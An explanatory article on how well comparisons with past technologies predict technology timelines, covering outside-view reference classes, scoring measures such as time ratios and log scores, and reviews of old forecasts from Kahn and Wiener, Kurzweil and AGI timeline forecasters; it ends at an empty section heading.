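# How well comparisons with past technologies have predicted technology timelines

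## How a comparison with past technologies gives a date

Technology forecasting means predicting when a technology will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became a structured discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to know which fields of research would matter to its military. Private companies took it up in the 1960s and 1970s. Some forecasters poll experts and some build models. Many compare the new technology with older ones and use their history to estimate a date.

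One example is forecasting when machines will match people at intellectual work, an ability usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The research group Epoch AI collected forecasts of AGI and similar events as they stood in 2022, and three of them use quite different comparisons.

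Ajeya Cotra compared machines with the human brain by estimating how much computation it took nature to produce the brain's abilities, then projecting when a developer could afford as much. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious goals that scientific fields have set, and asked how often such fields succeed within a given number of years. A third model compares future AI research with past AI research. Its builders counted major discoveries since 1945, guessed what share of the necessary ones had already been made, and assumed the rest would come at the same steady pace.

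| What the forecaster compared AI with | Year by which the chance reaches 10% | Year by which it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The computation behind the human brain | 2031 | 2052 |
| Other ambitious research goals | 2044 | after 2100 |
| The pace of past AI discoveries | 2060 | after 3000 |

Some of these figures come from curves that Epoch AI fitted to the few points a forecaster had published, and the forecasters did not all define their target in the same way. Those differences are too small to explain a gap between 2052 and some year beyond 3000. Most of the gap comes from the choice of comparison. All the years in the table are still in the future, so nobody can yet say which comparison was most accurate. But the predicted dates of many older forecasts of the same kinds have passed, so those forecasts can be checked with a scoring rule.

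### The outside view and the inside view

The theory behind such comparisons comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) advised forecasters to separate two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. Forecasters now call a forecast based on the details of the present case an inside view, and one based on the outcomes of similar past cases an outside view. The past cases that a forecaster treats as similar are the reference class.

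The terms "inside view" and "outside view" grew out of an episode from the 1970s that Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'*. He had assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, each member wrote down how long the draft would still take, and the guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% of them had never finished and that the others had taken between seven and ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess of about two years. The team finished eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view here "surely a fluke" and argues for it on general grounds instead, saying that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where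 the answer lies.

Detailed knowledge of a project can make a forecast worse because, as Kahneman and Tversky explain, people underestimate how likely it is that at least one of many unlikely problems will occur. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, the workers do not strike and the weather holds. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A planner who examines the hazards one by one may dismiss all ten. The completion times of past projects already reflect whatever went wrong, foreseeable or not. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later added, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), that decision makers tend to see their own problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

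The original proposal did not throw the inside view away. Kahneman and Tversky had the expert make an intuitive estimate and then pulled it toward the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and past outcomes. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. An editor with no predictive skill (ρ = 0) should forecast the average. Using the formula therefore requires a class with a known average and some record of how good earlier predictions were.

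### From a reference class to a date

Bent Flyvbjerg, a specialist in large projects, turned the idea into a procedure for planners. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the steps. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The forecaster then arranges the outcomes of those projects as a probability distribution, and finally places the new project in that distribution. The forecaster does not try to predict the particular events that will delay the project.

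Overruns on past projects can be applied to a new project's schedule to estimate when it will finish. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects compared planned and actual schedules, from the full business case to opening day, for the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). Half of the 340 roads overran by 11% or less, and 80% overran by 57% or less. If a ministry approves a road in January 2027 and expects it to open five years later, in January 2032, the median overrun moves the opening to July 2032. A ministry that wants 80% confidence should announce November 2034. For railways, the corresponding overruns were 20% and 61%, so the same five-year plan would give January 2033 and early 2035.

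There is some evidence that forecasting from reference classes works. A review by Oxford Global Projects cites a study of 420 building projects in Turkey in which reference classes gave the most accurate cost forecasts in the early stages. The consultancy has a stake in the method because it maintains the database used for such forecasts, but the finding agrees with what the theory predicts for buildings.

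### Why inventions are harder than roads

Construction suits the outside view because there are so many past projects to compare. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the cost overruns of 11,011 projects of 23 types, including 2,086 roads and 300 hydroelectric dams. Each project was finished and has both an estimated and a final cost. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar past projects enough for a useful reference class, and only one of the 23 types, nuclear decommissioning, has fewer, with 16. The choice of class still matters a good deal, because solar farms cost 1% more than planned on average and nuclear power plants 120% more.

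Inventions offer far fewer cases, and the cases resemble one another less. Davidson found two good candidates in the last 10,000 years for technologies that had transformed work and society as thoroughly as AGI might, the Neolithic Revolution (the beginning of farming) and the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy therefore combines four reference classes. Ambitious goals of research fields gave at least a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. Famous mathematical conjectures gave 6%, based on how long they stayed open. Transformative technologies gave at most 9%, as did other exciting technologies now under development. Davidson gave the research goals the most weight and the conjectures the least, and acknowledges that other people would have judged differently.

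Kahneman and Tversky noted this difficulty in 1977. They wrote that the time a novel product needs to reach the market is hard to assign to any class because the past cases look too different from each other, and they called the date of an effective cure for leukemia an essentially unique problem. Their partial remedy was to compare percentage overruns, which may be quite similar for two technologies even when their development costs have nothing in common. Flyvbjerg's tables use the same method. But an overrun can only be measured against a plan, and AGI has no business case with an official opening date, so a forecaster can only measure how far earlier predictions missed.

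Fox remembered the curriculum teams that gave up, but histories of technology mostly cover inventions that arrived, so a class drawn from them can make success look more certain than it was. Flyvbjerg also concedes that a forecaster who relies on precedent will rarely predict something unprecedented. Kahneman and Tversky reply that anyone who tries to spot exceptional outcomes will raise many false alarms for each correct one. That is a strong reply to a publisher, who can average the errors over many books. It is weaker for someone asking about a single invention with very large consequences, where one miss may matter more than several false alarms. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an objection recorded on LessWrong, adds that the supporting experiments used new cases very like the old ones, and that in a dispute about an invention each side can insist on its own class.

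Forecasters can be systematic even with only a handful of cases. The National Research Council committee describes a procedure by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong. An administrator writes a careful definition of the situation to forecast and recruits experts, preferably at least five. The experts list every past situation they consider similar, rate how similar each one is, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. The administrator then applies a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the highest-rated analogy. Fixing the rule in advance prevents the administrator from picking a favourite after seeing the answers, but it doesn't correct for experts who misjudge the similarity.

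### Four arguments from history

Most public arguments about the timing of a technology rely on looser comparisons instead of these procedures. Four such comparisons are common in debates about AI and other technologies.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured past rate of improvement into the future. The standard example is Moore's law, the steady growth in the processing capability of computers. The forecaster takes a series of measurements, such as the speed or price of computer chips, and finds the year in which the extended line reaches the level the technology needs. If a quantity doubles every *d* years and must grow by a factor *F*, the wait is *d* × log₂ *F* years, so a thousandfold improvement at one doubling every two years takes about 20 years. The method fails when whatever drove the trend changes.

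The computing-power argument dates a machine ability by estimating how much computation it requires, then using the trend in what developers can buy to project when they will be able to afford that much. For AI, Karnofsky asks in *AI Timelines* (2021) what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try. The estimate of required computation is the weak point. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's figures run from about 10²⁴ operations, if training resembles a human lifetime, to about 10⁵² if it resembles the whole of evolution. Even if affordable computation doubled every year, getting from the low figure to the high one would take about 93 years.

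According to the slow-spread argument, a new technology will take decades to spread because earlier industrial technologies did. Its proponents count the years between the first working version of, say, electric power and its general use, and expect a similar delay for the new technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main current version of this argument for AI, placing AI alongside electricity and the internet as transformative but "normal" technologies.

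The missed-dates argument is that a forecast should be discounted because earlier forecasts of the same event were too early. It starts from a list of dates that passed without the event and leads to a later date or a lower probability, usually without naming a year. The economist John Quiggin (2026) makes the classic form of the argument in *The Singularity has been postponed*, where he writes, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away." Davidson calculated how much such a failure should lower a forecast. He found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but that this failure alone gives no reason to go below 5%. Forecasts can also be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months of AI progress and found most of them too slow.

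### Ability, product and widespread use

People making these arguments often misunderstand each other because they predict dates for different events. The arrival of a technology has at least three milestones: the ability, when someone shows that it works; the product, when the public can buy it; and widespread use, when most potential users have it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), divides the process more finely, but three milestones are enough to sort most forecasts.

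The milestones can be decades apart, as they were for the microwave oven. Percy Spencer, an engineer at the American company Raytheon, cooked food with microwaves in 1945. A model for the home went on sale in 1955, but most American households did not own one until the late 1980s. A 1945 prediction that "microwave cooking will arrive by 1960" would have been correct if "arrive" meant that the technology worked or that people could buy it for their homes, but more than 25 years too early if it meant widespread use.

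Forecasts of AI are often just as loose. Davidson's definition of AGI includes cost as well as ability, so a program that matched people at ten times the cost would not count. Karnofsky forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which depends partly on what people do with the machines. A forecaster can accept both the computing-power argument, which gives a date for the ability, and the slow-spread argument, which gives one for widespread use, and expect a machine to work in one decade and most people to have it several decades later. The distinction also matters when a forecast misses its date. If someone had promised a microwave oven in every kitchen by 1960, the failure of that promise would have been a good reason to distrust the next forecast about kitchens, but no reason to doubt that the oven worked.

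## How to score an old comparison

A forecaster can choose a good comparison and still miss the date because of bad luck or poor data, so a researcher needs many cases to learn whether a kind of comparison works. One way to get them is to collect published forecasts, note which comparison lay behind each, and check what happened. The other is to hindcast, which means turning the comparison into a rule, applying it to a past year with only the data available then, and comparing the result with what followed.

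As an invented example of a hindcast, suppose some machine ability needed computers 32 times faster than those of 1990, and speeds had been doubling every two years. Reaching that speed would take five doublings, or ten years, so trend extrapolation would have predicted 2000. If the ability appeared in 2003, the prediction was three years early. The researcher can repeat the test from other starting years and for other technologies, as economists have done with the falling costs of industrial products. Published forecasts are scarcer and messier, but they were made without knowledge of the outcome, whereas a researcher designing a hindcast usually knows it and may choose a rule or a set of technologies that happens to fit.

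### Three measures

The time ratio is the actual lead time divided by the predicted one. If a forecaster predicts 10 years and the event takes 15, the ratio is 1.5. If it takes 7, the ratio is 0.7. A five-year delay matters much less in a 50-year forecast, where the ratio is only 1.1. The geometric mean is the right average for ratios. If one event takes twice as long as predicted and another takes half as long, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecasters were too optimistic overall.

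Some graders pass or fail a forecast according to its ratio. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked several hundred old forecasts for Open Philanthropy and passed those whose event arrived within 30% of the predicted lead time, which means a ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. Pass rates under such a rule should be compared with those of random guesses, which will also pass if the tolerance is wide enough. Mullins calculated that a random guess would pass 21% of the time under the 30% rule, and 60% of the time if the tolerance were 100%. Guesses also pass more often over longer periods. On the same assumptions, a random guess has a 12% chance of passing as a ten-year forecast and a 32% chance as a 30-year one, so equal pass rates for the two would not mean equal skill.

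Many forecasters give a range of years with a probability attached. Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such ranges, and it should match the stated probability. Cotra's forecast, for example, puts a 40% chance on the years between 2031 and 2052. One outcome can't show whether 40% was right. But if a forecaster publishes twenty ranges at 80% confidence, about 16 should contain the outcome, and if only nine do, the ranges are too narrow. A forecaster can still pass this test with ranges too wide to be useful.

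The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. It rewards both precision and honesty about uncertainty. A forecast that gave 100% to the right outcome scores 0, and all other scores are negative. In an invented example, comparison A, perhaps a trend in computer speeds, gives an event a 60% chance of happening in the first decade, 30% in the second and 10% later. Comparison B, perhaps the slow spread of an industrial machine, gives 10%, 30% and 60%.

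| When the event happens | Score of comparison A | Score of comparison B |
|---|---|---|
| First decade | −0.51 | −2.30 |
| Second decade | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Later | −2.30 | −0.51 |

If the event comes after the second decade, B scores 1.79 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 6, because B gave that outcome six times the probability that A did. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour B by six to one. If the event comes in the second decade, the scores are identical and the case doesn't show which comparison is better, even though the two forecasts looked completely opposed. Scores from separate events add up, so a few informative cases can settle a question that many uninformative ones leave open. The penalty for false certainty has no limit, and a forecaster who gives an outcome zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens.

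### Events that have not happened yet

Nobody can calculate a time ratio for an event that has not happened, and leaving such events out distorts the average. Mullins's trimmed sample had 58 expert forecasts, but only 19 were used to calculate the average error, because only those had an event with a date. On average, those 19 events happened about six years earlier than the experts had said. That average makes the experts look too pessimistic, even though most of what they forecast had not happened. A fairer record would include a minimum ratio for each event that is still open. If someone said in 2006 that an event was ten years away, and it has still not happened at the end of 2026, the ratio is at least 2.

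The log score works directly on cases that are still open. Suppose ten years have passed in the invented example without the event. A gave this outcome a probability of 40% and B gave it 90%, so A scores −0.92 so far and B scores −0.11. A's remaining probability is now split 75% to 25% between the second decade and later. If the event comes after the second decade, A adds the logarithm of 0.25, which is −1.39, for a final score of −2.30, as before.

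By the same arithmetic, a few years of waiting can reveal little about cautious forecasts. Cotra gave her event a 10% chance by 2031, so if it has not happened by the end of that year, her forecast loses about 0.11. The forecast based on the pace of past AI discoveries, which does not reach a 10% chance until 2060, loses almost nothing. The scores would differ much more if the event happened by 2031. If the slower forecast had given that a 1% chance, it would score 2.3 below Cotra's.

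Forecasters can start scoring a forecast before its final date by checking its predictions about intermediate steps. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions for quantities such as benchmark scores and computing budgets. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts actual progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Pace is the inverse of the time ratio, so this corresponds to ratios between about 1.1 and 1.4. The group calculates that at a steady 75%, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These dates hold only if the measured quantities and the final event keep falling behind schedule at the same rate.

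A verdict of "too early to grade" is more useful if the grader says what evidence would settle it. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by an outside grader, covers eight major predictions from an essay that expected AGI by 2027. It marks two as too early to grade and lists the evidence that would reverse each of the eight verdicts.

### Vague milestones

These measures all assume that the grader knows what the forecaster predicted. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found many too imprecise to judge. Mullins dealt with this problem by defining vague terms. "Soon" meant one to five years, and "long term" meant 11 to 25. "Likely" counted as a prediction that the event would happen, but statements using "may" or "could" did not count as forecasts. Even so, Mullins's team could check only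 435 of 761 usable forecasts, for lack of time and information.

As with the microwave oven, whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the milestone chosen. According to Mullins, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed. Some forecasts are worded too unclearly to score. A study published in 1964 predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". The bazooka had been around since 1942, so Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast.

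Vague predictions also protect forecasters from low scores. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu scored the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions as 3% accurate, but could not give the trend forecaster John Naisbitt a percentage because his were too vague.

### The dispute over nuclear forecasts

People repeat a famous expert's mistake for decades and forget the dull forecasts that came true. Andy Hines, a consulting futurist, complains in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* that reporters collect failures such as the paperless office and so persuade readers that most forecasts fail. Defenders of forecasting choose their examples just as selectively. Muehlhauser, writing for Open Philanthropy, reported that most arguments he had seen about long-range forecasting were purely anecdotal.

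The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky, in an essay on AGI, use the same nuclear examples to argue that experts' confident dismissals of a technology are unsafe to rely on. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine", and by Ord's account the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within a few years he oversaw the first one. Both writers also cite Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. He flew two years later, which gives a time ratio of 0.04.

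Michael Aird's reply to Ord, *Failures in technology forecasting?*, bases much of its argument on Ord's own footnotes. When someone asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said ten percent. That gives him a log score of −2.30 on the event, but a good forecaster who says ten percent should see the event happen one time in ten. Over ten such forecasts with one event, the average score is −0.33, against −0.69 for someone who gave even odds every time. Without Fermi's other forecasts, nobody can tell whether he was a poor judge or an unlucky one. The Wright story comes from a speech Wright gave in 1908. He may have embellished it, or he may have been venting frustration in 1901 and not making a forecast. Rutherford's dismissal annoyed Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong, so it was hardly a coincidence that Szilard's idea followed.

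One unpersuaded reader argued that a dismissal that provokes the discovery makes experts' forecasts look even less dependable. Another said that if experts who privately believe ten percent usually say "remote" in public, listeners are no better off than if the experts were wrong. The second reader has a good point about what the public can learn from experts. But vagueness and error need separate treatment in scoring, because Fermi, who had been vague, gave a number as soon as someone asked for one.

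Aird's more damaging objection is to how the examples were chosen. If experts had made 1,000 forecasts about new technologies, a writer looking for failures could compile much the same list of four whether ten or 990 of the forecasts had failed. The list therefore gives almost no information about how often experts fail. Four forecasts drawn at random would be better evidence.

The examples show that an eminent scientist's dismissal doesn't settle the question, which is a large part of what Ord was arguing. But we can't use them to calculate how often such dismissals are wrong. We can't use Mullins's data for that either, because none of its forecasts said that something would *not* happen before a given date.

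### Reasons that were not the real ones

In his footnotes, Ord also raises the possibility that Rutherford saw the potential for a weapon and was trying to put people off. Ord thinks the lesson still holds, since the public could not trust what a leading authority said. But a grader testing physicists' judgment should not count a deliberate deception as an error. Consultants' forecasts pose a milder version of this problem. Hines considers a forecast good if it gets a client to think and act, whether or not it comes true.

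If a forecaster chooses a date by instinct and then cites Moore's law in support, the date's accuracy is little evidence for or against trend extrapolation. Even a forecaster with an explicit model may not take the date straight from it. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters had expected a superhuman AI programmer in 2030, while the group's earlier model gave December 2028. The forecaster had added time for whatever the model left out. A grader would need to score those two dates separately. Another member was struck that three methods, based on programmers' productivity, company revenue and the length of coding tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same answer. But that person had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views. A hindcast avoids the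 problem of hidden reasons because the rule is written down before anyone computes the date.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

In 2009 Hines graded 107 forecasts about 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in the 1990s. He gave them an average of 4.05 on a five-point scale, while more than a dozen fellow futurists gave them 3.42. The gap was widest, at 1.46 points, for forecasts about managing the world as a whole, and he gave lower scores than they did only on automation and information technology. He suspected that the other futurists would raise their scores if he could explain himself. He also attributed the gap to words such as "widespread" and "commonplace", which each grader could read differently.

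Hines scored the forecasts about 15 years before they were due and judged 66% of them to be "on track". He noted that this was close to the 68% another futurist had given forecasts from 1967, but that futurist was scoring forecasts that had already come due. Two of the forecasts Hines called on track, a global currency and the harvesting of Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions, had not come true by the end of 2025.

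Published scoring rules help, but they leave room for choice. The State of AI Report, an annual review that closes with predictions for the next 12 months, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first review of its scenario, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range instead, because the answer depended on which measures the group included and how it combined them. The group also wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure for its worst miss, public interest in AI. It dropped some old predictions for that update, which may be sensible, but it could already see how they had turned out.

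Brooks also marks his own predictions every year, and his dates are specific enough for readers to check the marks. When the wording is vaguer, outside judges are safer. Albright had eight experts from a range of scientific fields independently mark 100 old forecasts on a five-point scale. He counted a forecast as accurate only if its average mark reached the top two grades, so no single judge's reading of a vague phrase could decide the result.

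## What large reviews of technology forecasts found

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a military strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported that eight judges accepted fewer than half of them as good predictions that had come true in time.

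The judges gave their highest ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computing and communications had come true, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

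Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to extend. Such a trend can also sustain itself, because falling costs let more people try out new ideas, and their inventions push costs down further. Albright therefore advised forecasters to look for long-running trends in the underlying technology. The argument is plausible, but Albright made it after seeing which fields had done well. The 100 forecasts were also spread over nine fields, or about 11 per field, so one or two generous marks could change a field's score a good deal.

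### How good is 45%?

The overall result does not seem to depend on who graded the forecasts. Hines was surprised that Albright's figure was so much lower than the roughly 67% he had found for his own group's forecasts, so he graded the 100 forecasts himself. He concluded that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% had come close. He knew Albright and had read the panel's results first, so his grading was not an independent check on the panel's.

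Mullins found a lower success rate than Albright by using a stricter rule, which required an event to happen at about the right time rather than just by 2000. Of the 32 forecasts Mullins checked from the same book, on subjects that included population and the workforce, 12 (38%) passed. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1967 for 2000 passes only if the event happens between about 1990 and 2010. Three of the failures concerned population and employment levels that the world had already reached by 1969.

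The forecasters expected to do far better than 45%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, cites their remark that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. He considers whether they meant only that most items had a good chance, but finds evidence against this in their separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought the items on the main list were more likely than that, they must have given each one a probability above 83%.

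This confidence led to a poor log score. A forecaster who gave 90% to each of 100 events, of which 45 happened, would average −1.31, worse than the −0.69 from giving every event even odds. Kahn and Wiener had identified many real developments, but a reader who took their probabilities literally would have scored better by giving each development a 50% chance.

Muehlhauser also explains why we can't judge the forecasters' skill from the 45% figure. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 innovations, so there is nothing to compare the figure with. Anyone in the industry may have thought business use of computers was very likely.

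### Method and lead time

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts and recorded nine attributes of each, such as the forecaster's method, the lead time and the type of technology. Only method and lead time had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when lead times were shorter. The predicted events happened later than forecast about as often as they happened earlier.

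Fye and colleagues also concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best at predicting when. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team later extended the project to 1,055 checked forecasts and again found that those based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion. But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

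Mullins, who had worked on both of those studies, compared methods again in the 2018 review for Open Philanthropy. All the forecasts it covered were for at least ten years ahead, and only about 30% were about technology.

| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts checked | Share that passed the 30% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extended a measured trend | 80 | 48% |
| Described a trend without measuring it | 37 | 41% |
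| Built a model | 109 | 38% |
| Wrote scenarios or played simulation games | 133 | 30% |
| Asked experts | 61 | 16% |

If the methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 times. But the gap may reflect the quality of a few documents rather than the methods. Nearly all of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 study, and all 37 forecasts in the second row came from a single NASA report. Within the first row, NASA forecasters passed 68% of the time in one report on space, while forecasters at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization passed 20% of the time in a report on farming.

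Mullins's data also cast doubt on the idea that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only 33% of the expert forecasts in the trimmed sample had come true at any date, compared with 67% of those that extended a measured trend. The expert figure is based on that one 1964 study, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding, but it suggests that the finding depends on which experts a researcher samples.

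In every comparison of this kind, forecasters chose their own methods, and they could extend a trend only where someone had measured one. Governments count population, which grows smoothly, but nobody had a data series on human hibernation. Trend extrapolation may therefore score well partly because people use it on easier questions. Even so, a long, steady data series is a sign that a forecast date deserves more trust.

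Two reviews differ on whether forecasts become less accurate with longer lead times. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye's team judged 38% to 39% of forecasts with lead times of up to ten years successful, compared with 14% of longer ones. Mullins found no decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The choice of documents may explain some of the difference, since Open Philanthropy selected Mullins's documents partly for their analytical rigour.

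Those equal pass rates reflect less skill at longer lead times, because random guesses pass more often as the lead time grows. The ten-year forecasters passed nearly three times as often as someone guessing. At 21 to 36 years, a guess would pass between 23% and 38% of the time, so forecasters did only about as well as guessing. The 14% pass rate that Fye's team found for long forecasts is also no better than guessing, since a guess at a 15-year forecast would pass about 17% of the time. Both reviews therefore suggest that forecasters have some ability to date an event ten years away but very little at 30 years.

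### Military forecasts for 2020

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable conclusion. To find out whether long-range forecasts could guide military research, they collected 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000. The sources included a magazine article, a think tank's report, a scholar's book and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists each graded the statements alone, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and skipped any outside their expertise. The average grade was 0.76.

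A success rate of 14% and an average grade of 0.76 can both be right, because the reviews used different standards for a correct forecast. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as correct if it existed in any country by 2020, however early it had arrived. If someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain guided missile by 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks. Fye's team would mark it wrong, since the 30% rule requires the missile to arrive between about 2013 and 2027.

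The standard for existence was also fairly low. A system counted if it had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment. Kott and Perconti had a sensible reason for this, since armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons in quantity. But of the three milestones, their standard tests for ability and sometimes for a product, never for widespread use, so their result doesn't measure how well forecasters predict adoption.

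Some of their other choices are harder to defend. They removed the hedges from the original statements, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became a plain prediction, which could make a careful forecaster look wrong. They also left out statements that were too vague to grade, and they themselves settled disagreements among the graders. They report a still higher figure of 89% for statements that pointed to a promising area of research, whether or not the technology had arrived. By that standard, a forecast of human hibernation would count as correct if laboratories had made progress and were still working on it.

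In this review, accuracy varied with the kind of technology. Forecasts about gathering, processing and disrupting information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright had found the same pattern in civilian forecasts from 1967, and Fye's team found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others.

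Three reviews with different samples and graders agree, which is good evidence that the pattern is real but weaker evidence for Albright's explanation. Fye's team could not explain the pattern from their data, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons "far from obvious". Information technology differs from other fields in more than its steady trends. For example, a new program is usually cheaper to test than a new tank. Separating these explanations would require comparing fields outside computing that have steady trends with fields that don't.

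Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Albright's review has the same gap, because checking a list of predictions can reveal only false alarms. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten obvious things but missed the most important invention of the period would score 100%.

Their paper does describe one small study with a fairer design. In 1981 Parente and Anderson-Parente put together 18 possible developments in mental health care, nine that forecasters expected to happen and nine that they expected not to. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved correct. Guessing by coin toss would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in 20. This suggests some skill at predicting whether things will happen over 30 years, although with 18 cases it could still be luck.

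### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's record helps test whether steady trends in computing make forecasts accurate, since he argues that all technology improves exponentially and that computing shows this best. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 in detail. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided that description into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers graded. Of their ratings, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering site, 30% of ratings were true and 57% were false. Kurzweil had graded his own predictions and counted 102 correct out of 108.

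Part of the gap comes from how each side counted. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that if three predictions depend on a fourth, and the fourth fails, a strict grader records four misses where Kurzweil may see one. Successes can be overcounted in the same way. If Moore's law holds, someone can appear to have been right three times, about chips in laptops, chips in supercomputers and the speed of programs. The 172 predictions therefore provide fewer than 172 independent tests, but nobody knows how many fewer.

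The predictions also varied greatly in difficulty. Kurzweil wrote that drivers would use "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first statement false and the second true. A forecaster can raise his score by adding easy predictions that most things will stay the same. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked how he had calculated this, he called it a subjective impression. Volunteers who graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 marked only about 24% true or weakly true, which fits the evidence that accuracy falls as the lead time grows.

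These figures conflict less with Albright's 80% for computing than they seem to. Kahn and Wiener only had to predict that businesses would use computers widely, while Kurzweil predicted particular devices, how people would use them and how common they would be, all within ten years. His record does show that knowing how fast chips will improve helps a forecaster much less in predicting what people will do with them.

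### A direct test of analogies

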